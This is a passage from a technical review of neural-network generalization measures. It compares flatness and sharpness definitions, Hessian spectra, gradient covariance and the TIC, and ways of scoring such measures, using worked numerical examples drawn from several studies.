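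In the smallest example of the problem, the query and key have two weights each, and the network's output depends on them only through q₁k₁ + q₂k₂. The query (1, 0) with the key (1, 0) gives 1, and so does the query (3, 1) with the key (1, −2), since 3 − 2 = 1. If each weight can change by up to 10%, the first sum can rise to 1.21 and the second to 3 × 1.21 − 2 × 0.81 = 2.01. The two networks compute the same function, but the second is much sharper by this adaptive measure.

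da Silva and colleagues therefore treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point, and measure sharpness by moving along the shortest paths between such points. A first-order approximation of these paths gives adaptive sharpness again, and the higher-order terms turned out to be essential. With them, the measure correlated with generalization more strongly, for large vision transformers and language models, than any measure they knew of from earlier work.

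This directly addresses the transformer results, but it can't explain the ResNet results, because ResNets have no attention layers. Removing symmetries also leaves the definition of sharpness incomplete, because one still has to choose how to measure distance between the merged points, and different choices give different values for the trace.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a measure to work. For a network that fits its training data exactly under squared loss, low curvature after removing symmetries limits how quickly the output changes with the input. If new inputs lie close enough to training inputs, this also limits the generalization gap. However, the limit on the output's sensitivity is the curvature multiplied by Λ² and other constants, where Λ is the most that the first layer can stretch its input. The guarantee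 therefore still depends on the size of the weights, even among equally flat networks. Miyagawa's experiment, on a network with ten hidden units, tests a step that links training stability to flatness, but not whether flatness predicts the gap.

### Lowering the top eigenvalue on purpose

The correlations above come from networks that happen to differ in sharpness, and differences in learning rate may explain the differences in both sharpness and test error. An intervention changes sharpness deliberately while keeping as much else as possible fixed. If low sharpness itself improves generalization, lowering it by any method should help. A single intervention can mislead because it may have a second effect that cancels the benefit, but several different interventions are unlikely to all have such an effect.

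Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tried several. Most of their experiments used VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They stopped training at 99% training accuracy, so differences in test accuracy are nearly the same size as differences in the gap between training and test error.

| Intervention | Top eigenvalue of H | Test accuracy |
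|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together, small batches | falls | stays about the same |
| Stronger SAM penalty, small batches | falls | rises |
| Stronger SAM penalty, large batches | falls | stays the same or falls slightly |
| Batch normalization added, high learning rate | changes little | rises |

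The first four VGG-11 results with large and small batches come from networks without batch normalization, as do the SAM results. In networks with batch normalization, a higher learning rate and SAM each improved accuracy, even for large batches. At low learning rates, adding batch normalization lowered accuracy, while the top eigenvalue again changed little in most settings.

Kaur and colleagues also tested dropout on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Dropout rates up to 0.2 improved accuracy. Higher rates lowered the top eigenvalue further but reduced accuracy. A network with a dropout rate of 0.7 was flatter than one with 0.1 but generalized worse.

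Kaur and colleagues compared large-batch and small-batch networks with similar top eigenvalues and found that the small-batch ones were much more accurate. This rules out the possibility that flatness helps only when the top eigenvalue is below some threshold that the large-batch networks never reached. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) had already reported that regularized networks on CIFAR-100 tended to have larger top eigenvalues than unregularized ones and still generalized better.

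These results are strong evidence against the top eigenvalue as a general predictor. They don't rule out other definitions of sharpness, and Kaur and colleagues say their findings may not hold for the trace.

### The edge of stability

The top eigenvalue is a poor guide to large-batch networks because gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only when the curvature is below 2/η. If the loss has curvature h along some direction, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At h = 15 the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. At h = 25 the factor is −1.5, so each step moves the weights further away.

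In practice, the top eigenvalue in full-batch training tends to reach this boundary and stay around 2/η, or slightly above it, while the loss keeps falling. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Training can continue there because the loss of a real network is not exactly quadratic, so the growing oscillations push the weights into flatter regions before training diverges.

The final top eigenvalue is then roughly 2 divided by the learning rate, whatever the network has learned. In Kaur and colleagues' large-batch experiments, the measured eigenvalues were close to this value and nearly the same with and without batch normalization. Because the learning rate largely determines the top eigenvalue, the eigenvalue cannot explain differences in generalization between networks trained with the same learning rate.

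### Using the whole spectrum

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Hessian but uses all of its eigenvalues. At the edge of stability, with a constant learning rate, the weights may never settle at one point and instead keep moving within a limited region. The paper bounds the worst generalization gap in that region. Leaving aside several other terms, the bound grows with the square root of the region's dimension divided by the number of training examples. The paper's Sharpness Dimension is an upper limit on the region's dimension.

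To estimate it, take the Hessian H of a small batch at the trained weights and compute |1 − ηα| for each eigenvalue α. This is the factor by which one training step stretches or shrinks a small difference between two sets of weights along that direction. Sort the logarithms of these factors from largest to smallest, call them λ₁, λ₂ and so on after averaging over batches, and add them up for as long as the total is not negative. If this takes in j directions, then

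Sharpness Dimension = j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ) / |λⱼ₊₁|

Here are two networks with four weights each and η = 0.1. They have the same trace, 39, and the same top eigenvalue, 25.

| Eigenvalues of H | Factors, sorted | Sharpness Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 8, 5, 1 | 1.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.43 |
| 25, 5, 5, 4 | 1.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.79 |

In the first network, one step enlarges areas that span the first two directions, because 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35. Volumes that include the third direction shrink. In the second network, even areas shrink, because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. The fraction after the whole number measures how close a step comes to preserving volume when the next direction is included.

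Tuci and colleagues tested the measure on networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes. For a three-layer MNIST network with 12,960 weights, they could compute every eigenvalue. The Sharpness Dimension had the highest correlation with the gap, while λ₁ alone, which depends on the most unstable direction, had a weak negative correlation. For a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, they had to estimate the spectrum. The Sharpness Dimension computed from this estimate had the best overall Kendall's τ, but a measure based on the path of the weights during training did slightly better on the average of the separate scores for learning rate and batch size.

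The largest test used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. The team trained it with the AdamW optimizer, using 36 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Classical sharpness, the size of the top eigenvalue, had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss, meaning that flatter models tended to have larger gaps. Smoothed estimates of the Sharpness Dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across AdamW and two forms of SGD.

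The evidence that the top eigenvalue fails here is stronger than the evidence that the Sharpness Dimension succeeds. The factor |1 − ηα| describes a plain gradient step, but AdamW takes a different kind of step, and the theory does not yet cover it. The learning rate also appears in the formula, so the Sharpness Dimension may predict the gap partly because the learning rate does. Comparing it with the learning rate alone would help settle this. Still, the MNIST results suggest that the Hessian contains useful information beyond its largest eigenvalue.

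### Flat networks that memorize

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that curvature does not fully account for generalization. The experiments use grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data, stays near chance on new data for a long time, and then quite suddenly starts to generalize. Small transformers learned to add numbers modulo 97 or 113 with weight decay, SAM, both, or neither.

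Networks trained with SAM alone became substantially flatter but kept memorizing, while those trained with weight decay alone eventually generalized. Combining the two produced generalization in as little as a quarter of the epochs that weight decay alone needed, or as little as about half the gradient computations. In this setting, flatness sped up generalization once weight decay had made it possible.

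Harwani also proves that the trace of H can be the same for a network that memorizes and one that generalizes. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The memorizing network has one hidden unit per training example, which responds only to that example, so the network outputs zero for every new input. The generalizing network needs only four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers.

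The theorem compares the trace with the squared norm of the weights. The same construction gives values for other measures. The table uses 10 inputs, 100 training examples and Harwani's scale parameter set to 1.

| Quantity | Memorizing network | Generalizing network |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the weights | 9,200 | 16 |
| Trace of H | 12 | 12 |
| Top eigenvalue of H | 0.12 | at least 1 |
| Trace of the adaptive Hessian | 92 | 4 |

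The top eigenvalue is misleading here because it makes the memorizing network look flatter. The adaptive trace ranks the two networks correctly, since it multiplies the curvature along each weight by the weight's squared size. Harwani's theorem therefore shows that the plain trace is inadequate, but not that every definition of sharpness is. Since the adaptive trace succeeds by including the size of the weights, one could also count this as evidence for pairing sharpness with complexity.

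Grokking is also a hard test for the Sharpness Dimension. Tuci and colleagues tracked this measure in small networks that learned addition modulo 97. In one run, it dropped steeply just as test accuracy jumped, but it rose again after test accuracy had reached 100%, when training and test error no longer differed.

### What would decide between the two explanations

There is good evidence that researchers have often measured the wrong thing. The top eigenvalue largely reflects the learning rate at the edge of stability, and normalizing the logits changed one correlation on ImageNet from −0.55 to 0.46. For the ResNets, a larger perturbation changed the correlation for raw worst-case sharpness from −0.36 to 0.26. Cheng and colleagues also got much better results with larger perturbations, but perturbation size alone does not explain the improvement. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues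 computed average-case adaptive sharpness with a radius of 0.8, larger than the 0.5 that Cheng and colleagues used, and every correlation was negative. The two teams also varied different training choices, and Cheng and colleagues predicted the gap in loss and paired sharpness with complexity.

In principle, curvature alone cannot predict the generalization gap. In the regression example used to explain the TIC, noisier labels widen the gap but leave H unchanged, so no measure computed from H alone can detect the difference. Whether this matters much among ordinary networks trained on the same data is an empirical question. It is hard to answer if researchers can respond to each failure with a new definition, because with enough definitions and perturbation sizes, some combination will fit any one collection of networks.

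A better experiment would fix the definition first:

1. Choose one measure and one perturbation size on one set of networks, and change neither afterwards.
2. Train new networks, on other datasets and architectures, and lower the measure by several routes, such as a higher learning rate, smaller batches, SAM and dropout. Run each with and without weight decay, and stop all of them at the same training loss.
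3. Find networks that have the same value of the measure but reached it by different routes, and compare their gaps in error.

If the gaps match, the old definitions were the problem. If they differ consistently by route, the chosen measure leaves something out, and researchers can check whether the weight norm or the gradient covariance explains the difference. A single failure would rule out only the measure tested, but repeated failures of measures that remove all known symmetries and use the whole spectrum would be hard to attribute to bad definitions. Kaur and colleagues have already tested the top eigenvalue this way, and it failed.

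## Does gradient covariance add anything to the Hessian?

In the regression used to explain the TIC, noisier labels widen the generalization gap and raise the gradient covariance C, but leave the Hessian H unchanged. So C can contain information that H lacks, though it may add little in practice. If C equalled 2H in every network, the TIC term Tr(H⁻¹C)/n would be 2k/n, where k is the number of curved directions, and we could compute it from H alone. C adds information only if its relation to H differs between networks.

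### What the Hessian records about the data

H is an average of second derivatives over the data, so it changes with the inputs. In the same regression, inputs ten times as large made H 100 times as large. Naganuma and colleagues mistakenly write that H does not depend on the distribution of the input data, and that it is therefore natural to consider C as well.

H can also depend on how many examples each class has. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive this for linear networks trained with squared error. They assume that the inputs have the same variance v in every direction, that the layers are balanced (roughly, that all layers stretch their inputs by the same factors), and that the network fits its labels exactly. Then

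top eigenvalue of H = L · v^(1/L) · a^(1 − 1/L)

where L is the number of layers and a is the share of examples in the largest class. For two layers and v = 1, this is 2√a. With ten equal classes it is 0.63, and with half of the examples in one class it is 1.41. The network becomes more than twice as sharp, although a dataset dominated by one class should be easier to learn.

The relation still held with ordinary random starting weights, and roughly held with a nonlinear activation function. On raw images, which vary much more in some directions than in others, sharpness no longer followed the class shares consistently.

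What H can miss is how far the labels lie from the predictions, as in the three-example model worked by hand earlier.

### When H, F and C coincide

The Fisher matrix F shows when C is redundant. With cross-entropy, the loss on an example with label y is −log q(y), where q(y) is the network's probability for that label. Differentiating twice gives

∇²ℓ = ggᵀ − ∇²q(y)/q(y)

where g is the gradient. Now average over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The last term becomes Σ q(y) · ∇²q(y)/q(y), which is the second derivative of Σ q(y). Probabilities always add up to 1, so this derivative is zero. The average curvature therefore equals the average of ggᵀ, which is F. H and C are the same two averages with labels from the data. If the data follow the network's predicted probabilities, all three matrices are equal.

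Suppose a model's only weight is its logit, so it gives label 1 the same probability p for every input, and a fraction s of the labels are 1. Then the Hessian H and the Fisher information F both equal p(1 − p), and the uncentered gradient covariance C is s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p². If p and s are both 0.9, all three are 0.09. If p stays at 0.9 but only half of the labels are 1, H and F are still 0.09, but C rises to 0.41.

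Thomas and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart the matrices can be:

‖F − H‖² ≤ β₁D and ‖F − C‖² ≤ β₂D

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and β₁ and β₂ bound the typical size of the second derivatives and the gradient products, respectively. D is the χ² divergence between the data and model distributions, which is (data probability − model probability)² / model probability, summed over the labels and averaged over inputs. It is zero when the two distributions match.

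D can be large even when the loss is low. If the network gives the correct label a probability of q, that example contributes (1 − q)/q to D. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the example's cross-entropy from 4.6 to 6.9, but raises its contribution to D from 99 to 999. A few confident mistakes can therefore make the bound too loose to be useful. In the experiments, F and C sometimes differed substantially on the training set even when the training loss was low.

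### How closely C follows H in trained networks

Thomas and colleagues compared the scale of the matrices by the ratio of their traces, and their direction by the cosine between them, which is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. In their small image classifiers, H started out poorly aligned with F and C, but the alignment improved quickly, and all three pairs soon had cosines far above those of random low-rank matrices. H and F also had similar scales, while C had a larger one.

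Direction could have mattered a great deal. The same paper simulates a quadratic loss with 20 weights, whose curvatures are 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 400, and adds gradient noise with a total variance of 20, distributed in three ways. The last column gives how many updates Newton's method needed to bring the loss within 0.01 of its minimum. The trace columns follow from these settings.

| Noise in each direction | Tr(C)/Tr(H) | Tr(H⁻¹C) | Newton updates |
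|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to curvature | 0.007 | 0.14 | 29 |
| Equal | 0.007 | 1.6 | 315 |
| Inversely proportional to curvature | 0.007 | 13.6 | 2,663 |

The TIC term, Tr(H⁻¹C), gives more weight to gradient noise in flat directions, just as Newton's method amplifies that noise by multiplying each gradient by H⁻¹. H and the total noise are the same in all three rows, but Tr(H⁻¹C) varies by a factor of nearly 100. The trained networks resembled the first row, where C is proportional to H, so only the constant of proportionality can vary.

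The trace ratio measures exactly that multiple. If C = αH, then Tr(C)/Tr(H) = α. Here are three invented networks with the same number of curved directions and the same amount of training data:

| Network | Tr(H) | Tr(C) | Tr(C)/Tr(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 3 |

The TIC estimates a gap three times as large for network 3 as for network 1. Tr(H) ranks the networks in the reverse order, and Tr(C) ranks network 3 last. This could explain why the ratio predicted the gap in Naganuma and colleagues' larger experiments when neither trace did alone.

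A high cosine is weaker evidence of proportionality than it seems, because the largest entries dominate it. Suppose H has curvatures 100 and 1, and C has variances 100 and 10 in the same directions. The cosine is 0.996 and the trace ratio is 1.09, both close to the value of 1 they would have if the matrices were equal. But Tr(H⁻¹C) is 1 + 10 = 11, when equal matrices would give 2. C may therefore contain information about flat directions that is missing from both the cosine and the trace ratio.

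### Noise that grows faster than curvature

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, compared noise and curvature direction by direction. Within one fully connected layer, they took the 1,000 directions with the most curvature and fitted

Cᵢᵢ ∝ Hᵢᵢ^γ

where Cᵢᵢ is the noise variance in a direction and Hᵢᵢ is its curvature. The points lay very close to this curve. For squared error γ was near 1, which means proportionality. For cross-entropy it was above 1 and reached about 1.4. At 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another has about 630 times the noise.

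Their explanation is that H averages the Hessians of individual examples, while C is roughly proportional to the average of their squares. Replacing one training example with a similar one from the same class slightly changes the layer's input. Keeping the original example and shifting the weights by a small amount Δw can produce the same layer output. The gradients of the two examples therefore differ by about hΔw, where h is the original example's Hessian. Covariance uses squared differences, so h appears squared in C. The argument requires Δw to be small and to have no preferred direction.

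Suppose that in a sharp direction, half of the examples have curvature 15 and the rest 5, and in a flat direction, half have curvature 2 and the rest 0. The average curvatures are 10 and 1, which differ by a factor of 10. The noise depends on the average squared curvatures, which are 125 and 2, so it differs by a factor of about 60. Zhang, Yang and Tu prove that if noise scales as curvature to the power γ, then γ must lie between 1 and 2 near a minimum where no example's Hessian has negative eigenvalues.

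The two losses differ because, with cross-entropy, examples with high curvature tended to have it in the layer's sharpest directions, so squaring gave those directions extra weight. When the researchers replaced each example's top eigenvalue with the average, γ fell towards 1 for cross-entropy and hardly changed for squared error.

With γ = 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature contributes about six times as much to the TIC term, whereas all directions would contribute equally if C were proportional to H. A fixed power law would still make C largely redundant, since one could calculate C from H up to a constant. C adds information if the power law varies, which it does to some extent. In one MNIST network, γ fell from layer to layer towards the output, and in other tests it changed with the batch size and learning rate. Whether these differences help predict the generalization gap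 is an open question.

### Using gradient covariance alone

A measure based on C alone cannot distinguish examples that disagree more from weights that have larger effects. In the regression with larger inputs, C rose by a factor of 100 and the gap did not change. One might still drop H if C reflects curvature as well as noise, since C requires only first derivatives. In Jiang and colleagues' main comparison, gradient variance also correlated positively, though weakly, with the gap for every training choice.

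Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Variance*, found that gradient variance was not comparable across networks of different sizes. They proposed a measure that follows the noise through to the network's outputs:

1. Take several random training batches and compute the weight update that each would cause.
2. Apply each update separately to the same starting weights.
3. Record the logits that the resulting networks give for one training example.
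4. Divide the variance of these logits by their average squared size, and average the result over examples.

Suppose the output for an example is w₁ + w₂, and two batches would move the weights by (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1). The updates are opposite, so the gradient variance is high. But neither update changes the output, so the optimization variance is zero.

Gradient variance tracked test accuracy somewhat during training, but less closely than optimization variance. Across eight widths of ResNet-18, optimization variance had a correlation of −0.94 with test accuracy. It did not track test accuracy well across architectures such as VGG and ResNet, so accounting for the outputs solves only part of the problem. These results also concern test accuracy, not the generalization gap.

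Total gradient variance also leaves out the direction of the noise. In *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise*, Wen, Luk and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 4,096 images. In some large-batch runs they added noise to imitate small batches, using either the full matrix C or only its diagonal. Both versions raised the gradient variance to about the small-batch level. With the full matrix, training slowed to about the small-batch pace, but with the diagonal it stayed almost as fast as large-batch training without added noise.

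For a quadratic loss, convergence depends on noise weighted by curvature, Tr(HC), where H is the Hessian and C is the gradient covariance. If H = [2, 1 ; 1, 2], noise with covariance H and noise with only the diagonal of H as its covariance both have a total variance of 4, but Tr(HC) is 10 for the first and 8 for the second.

This is good evidence that gradient variance alone does not determine training speed. It is weaker evidence that gradient variance alone does not determine generalization, because the runs with diagonal noise had similar gradient variance to the small-batch runs and generalized about as well.

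Naganuma and colleagues also cite *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* by Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) as having concluded that neither H nor C is sufficient alone. That paper studied two other measures. The first is the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the *input*, averaged over test images. The second applies to networks that are linear within each of many regions of input space, such as those made of ReLUs or similar units. It counts how often a path through shifted copies of an image crosses from one region to another.

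Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks and mostly kept those with perfect training accuracy, including 2,160 on CIFAR-10. The Jacobian norm correlated with the generalization gap on every dataset they tried, but the number of region changes did not, because it depended heavily on network size. One measure therefore worked well by itself, which is nearly the opposite of the claim attributed to the paper. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the approach to convolutional networks and found that sensitivity predicted test loss even before training.

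Thomas and colleagues consider the Jacobian norm one-sided. In one passage they list it among measures that use only curvature, which is misleading because H concerns changes in the weights, while the Jacobian norm measures sensitivity to the input, as they correctly say elsewhere. They object that it treats every change in the input alike, although new data may differ from the training data mainly in a few directions. If the test set were identical to the training set, the gap would be zero but the Jacobian norm would not.

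### The interpolation problem

Even if C contains useful information, it may not be visible on the training set. If a two-class network gives the correct label of every training example a probability of 1 − δ, the loss has a slope of size δ and a curvature of δ(1 − δ) with respect to the logit. C uses squared slopes, so it scales as δ². H scales roughly as δ, if we ignore the curvature of the logit itself and assume that the logit's derivatives stay about the same size.

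With δ = 0.01, these factors are 0.0001 for C and 0.0099 for H, a ratio of about 0.01. If H has 1,000 curved directions and there are 10,000 training examples, the TIC term is about 1,000 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.001.

The gap can be far larger. If the network is just as confident on new data but gets 10% of it wrong, each mistake has a loss of −ln 0.01, or 4.6, and the gap in loss is about 0.46. The table shows the same calculation for other values of δ.

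| δ | C/H, training data | C/H, new data | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 9.9 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 99.9 | 0.69 |

As the network becomes more confident, the generalization gap triples while the training-set ratio falls by a factor of about 100. The Hessian H also shrinks, so its trace on the training data would rank these networks in the wrong order too. When computed on new data, the ratio rises with the gap.

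### Calibrated networks and the soft rank

At δ = 0.1, the network in the table is 90% confident on new data and right 90% of the time, and C/H is exactly 1. Such a network is calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match how often the labels occur among inputs with the same prediction. Calibration is a weaker condition than matching the data distribution. If half of a set of images show cats, a network that gives every image a 0.5 probability of showing a cat is calibrated, even though its predictions don't distinguish the images with cats from those without.

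Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, who wrote *Flatness After All?*, argue that H is enough for calibrated networks if one summarizes it properly. They prove that H, F and C are equal over the whole data distribution if the network is calibrated and one further condition holds. The network's errors and confidence must be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs with respect to the weights. C then drops out of the TIC term, and adding the weight decay coefficient λ to each eigenvalue hᵢ of H before inverting gives the soft rank:

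rank_λ(H) = Tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹) = Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ)

A direction adds almost 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is far above λ, and almost 0 if its curvature is far below λ. For large training sets and small λ, the expected gap in loss is about the soft rank divided by n. Like the TIC, this result assumes a single best set of weights.

The soft rank can disagree sharply with older summaries of curvature. The table uses λ = 0.1:

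| Eigenvalues of H | Trace | Top eigenvalue | Soft rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 11 | 10.98 | 1.17 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 11 | 4 | 2.92 |

The first network is sharper as measured by the top eigenvalue, and the trace does not distinguish the two networks. The soft rank predicts that the second network's generalization gap will be about 2.5 times as large as the first's.

Rescaling also has a limited effect on the soft rank. In the two-weight ReLU network, with λ = 0.1, the rescaling that raised the trace of H from 2 to 100 raises the soft rank only from 0.95 to 1.00. The soft rank can never exceed the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which rescaling doesn't change.

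For a network that is not calibrated, Shoham and colleagues bring C back as a correction:

n × gap ≈ [Tr(C)/Tr(F)] × rank_λ(F)

The first factor compares the network's errors with its uncertainty, and the interpolation calculation shows why its value on the training set is misleading. The researchers therefore tested how well measures based on F alone could predict the generalization gap using only training data. They trained three small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the number of training examples, weight decay, batch size and learning rate.

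| Measure computed from training data | Kendall's τ with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank of F | 0.84 |
| Soft rank, layer-by-layer approximation | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, diagonal of F only | 0.68 |
| Trace of F | 0.28 |
| Top eigenvalue of F | 0.08 |

This is a strong result for curvature alone, and much of the trace's failure here seems to come from how it summarizes the matrix. But λ appears in the soft rank and was also one of the training choices. Raising λ lowers the soft rank by definition, and weight decay often narrows the gap, so part of the correlation may come from weight decay itself. Ranking the networks by λ alone would help check this.

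The correlation was also weaker among networks that were less well calibrated or more overfitted. The missing factor can vary widely in those networks, so C should be most useful there, provided it is estimated from held-out data.

Estimating the factor may not require gradients, however. Shoham and colleagues show that if C and F are proportional for the reasons they propose, the factor is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities divided by their average uncertainty. One can compute both from the network's predictions and the held-out labels. To test whether C adds anything, one could compare three predictors on the same networks: the soft rank alone, the soft rank multiplied by this ratio, and the full Tr(C(H + λI)⁻¹). If the full expression predicted no better than the soft rank multiplied by the ratio, C would add little more than a measure of overconfidence.

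## What should a measure be asked to predict?

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same measures because they test them differently. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, several measures ranked CIFAR-10 networks of different depths well, and magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.824. Dziugaite and colleagues trained similar networks to the same training loss, but on CIFAR-10 none of their 24 measures predicted the effect of depth much better than chance on average. Their networks had different depths from Jiang's and no dropout, and they excluded comparisons in which the two networks' generalization gaps were too close to tell apart.

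### Scoring by the worst environment

Dziugaite and colleagues object to average scores because a theory of generalization should hold across all the settings it covers. They combined five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training set sizes and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN), and trained each combination ten times, for 10,000 runs. They define an environment as a pair of settings that differ in one choice, such as two blocks of layers instead of three. Each environment contains 100 pairs of networks, with one network from each setting, and the study covers more than 1.6 million pairs in total.

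The sign error is the share of pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order:

sign error = average of ½[1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(M′ − M)]

G and G′ are the two networks' gaps in error, M and M′ are their values of the measure, and sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. A pair adds 0 if the gap and the measure put the two networks in the same order, and 1 if they disagree. In practice, Dziugaite and colleagues give more weight to pairs with clearly different gaps. With 10,000 test images, they leave out pairs whose gaps differ by less than about two percentage points.

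Here are the sign errors of two invented measures:

| Environment | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 or 50,000 training images | 0% | 30% |
| Learning rate 0.001 or 0.01 | 10% | 30% |
| 200 or 400 channels | 5% | 30% |
| 2 or 3 blocks | 5% | 30% |
| 4 or 5 blocks | 100% | 30% |
| Average | 24% | 30% |
| Worst | 100% | 30% |

On average, A does as well as magnitude-aware sharpness did in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. But someone who used A to choose between four and five blocks would be wrong every time. Scoring each measure by its worst environment ranks B first.

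All 24 real measures, like A, have at least one environment with a sign error of 100%. The worst case alone therefore can't rank them, and a coin flip would do better than all of them by that standard. Complete failure is also more likely than it sounds. If a training choice clearly changes both the gap and the measure, the measure tends to get all 100 pairs right or all 100 wrong, so the environment is little more than a single test. The study started with thousands of environments, which gave each measure many chances to fail this way. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report how each measure does in 90% of environments, and look at each training choice separately.

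Most measures correctly predicted the effect of training set size. Their formulas all divide by training set size, which helps, but the rest of the formula can grow as data are added. This happened with some products of layer norms, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

The effect of depth was much harder to predict, and many measures failed in most depth environments. One flatness measure, which scales the noise to each weight, did well when comparing networks of three and four blocks but failed completely when comparing four and five. Almost all of its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. On SVHN alone, path norm ranked networks of different depths correctly in every environment. Few width environments were usable, and every measure ranked nearly all pairs wrongly in at least one of them. For learning rate, measures based on norms did better than the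 others.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tried to predict the size of each gap by fitting a straight line from each measure to the gap in error. They chose the line with the smallest prediction error in its worst environment. Many of these lines predicted the gap better than a constant guess, so those measures contain some information about it. The 24 measures include neither gradient noise nor any summary of the Hessian H, so these results don't directly test either.

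### Clean and altered images

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* includes both. It trains three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and measures the gap in three regimes. The first uses the ordinary test images, and the second uses CIFAR-10-C, which degrades those images with noise, blur and similar defects. The third uses CIFAR-10-P, which turns each image into a short sequence of slightly different versions. The benchmark computes the measures from the original training images only. It also includes a separate target, the drop in accuracy from clean to degraded test images, which does not involve training accuracy.

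The table gives the granulated score Ψ, averaged over the three architectures. The benchmark uses the name "adaptive sharpness" for the measure in the first row, but the measure in the second row is closer to Kwon and colleagues' definition.

| Measure | Gap, clean images | Gap, CIFAR-10-C | Gap, CIFAR-10-P | Drop, clean to CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, highest over several step sizes | 0.194 | 0.143 | 0.237 | 0.055 |
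| Sharpness, noise scaled to each weight | 0.172 | 0.173 | 0.266 | 0.060 |
| Sharpness, one step size | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 | 0.092 |
| Trace of H | 0.034 | 0.169 | 0.247 | 0.112 |
| Top eigenvalue of H | 0.025 | 0.171 | 0.241 | 0.111 |
| Gradient variance, end of training | −0.014 | 0.175 | 0.241 | 0.136 |
| TIC term, diagonal version | −0.008 | 0.156 | 0.229 | 0.111 |
| Sum of the layers' log norms | 0.138 | −0.017 | −0.058 | −0.048 |

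On clean images, the measure in the first row scored highest, and gradient variance appeared useless. The two families predicted the gap on altered images about equally well. Gradient variance predicted the drop in accuracy better than any sharpness measure in the table.

Gradient variance scored near zero overall on clean images, but it scored 0.289 when only the learning rate changed and −0.228 when only weight decay changed. On CIFAR-10-C, both of these scores were about 0.18.

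The first two sharpness measures come closest to working across regimes, since their scores are positive in every column. But they are weak predictors, as a Ψ of 0.172 means getting about 41% of comparisons wrong. The averages also hide differences between architectures. On CIFAR-10-C, gradient variance scored 0.345 for one architecture and averaged about 0.09 for the other two. The scores may be low partly because every network trained for 100 epochs, whatever its training loss, whereas Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a fixed loss.

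### Targets that favour one measure over another

The main studies also differ in what they predict and in which data they use:

| Study | Target | Networks compared | Data for computing the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Gap in error | One design, several depths and widths | Training |
| Dziugaite and colleagues | Gap in error | One design, several depths and widths | Training |
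| Thomas and colleagues | Gap in loss | Five small architectures | Test |
| Naganuma and colleagues | Gap in loss | One architecture at a time | Validation |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Mainly test error | One architecture at a time | Training |
| Johnson and Zhang | Gap in loss | One architecture at a time | Held-out, without labels |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gap in loss | One at a time, and pooled | Training, for sharpness |
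| *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* | Gap in error | One architecture at a time | Training |

Predicting the gap in loss favours measures that respond to overconfidence. Suppose two networks have a training loss and training error near zero. Network A gets 10% of new examples wrong, each with the wrong class ahead by 2 logits. Network B gets only 6% wrong, but each time the wrong class is ahead by 5. If the correct answers contribute almost nothing to the loss, the gaps are:

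| Network | Gap in error | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 0.21 |
| B | 6 points | 0.30 |
| B, all logits halved | 6 points | 0.15 |

A measure of confidence could rank A and B correctly by loss but wrongly by error. Halving B's logits after training reverses the order by loss. The gap in loss is the better target for someone who relies on the predicted probabilities, for example to decide which cases need a second opinion, while the gap in error is better for someone who uses only the top answer. The good results for the TIC, the function norm and inconsistency all concern the gap in loss, so they don't show that these measures predict the gap in error.

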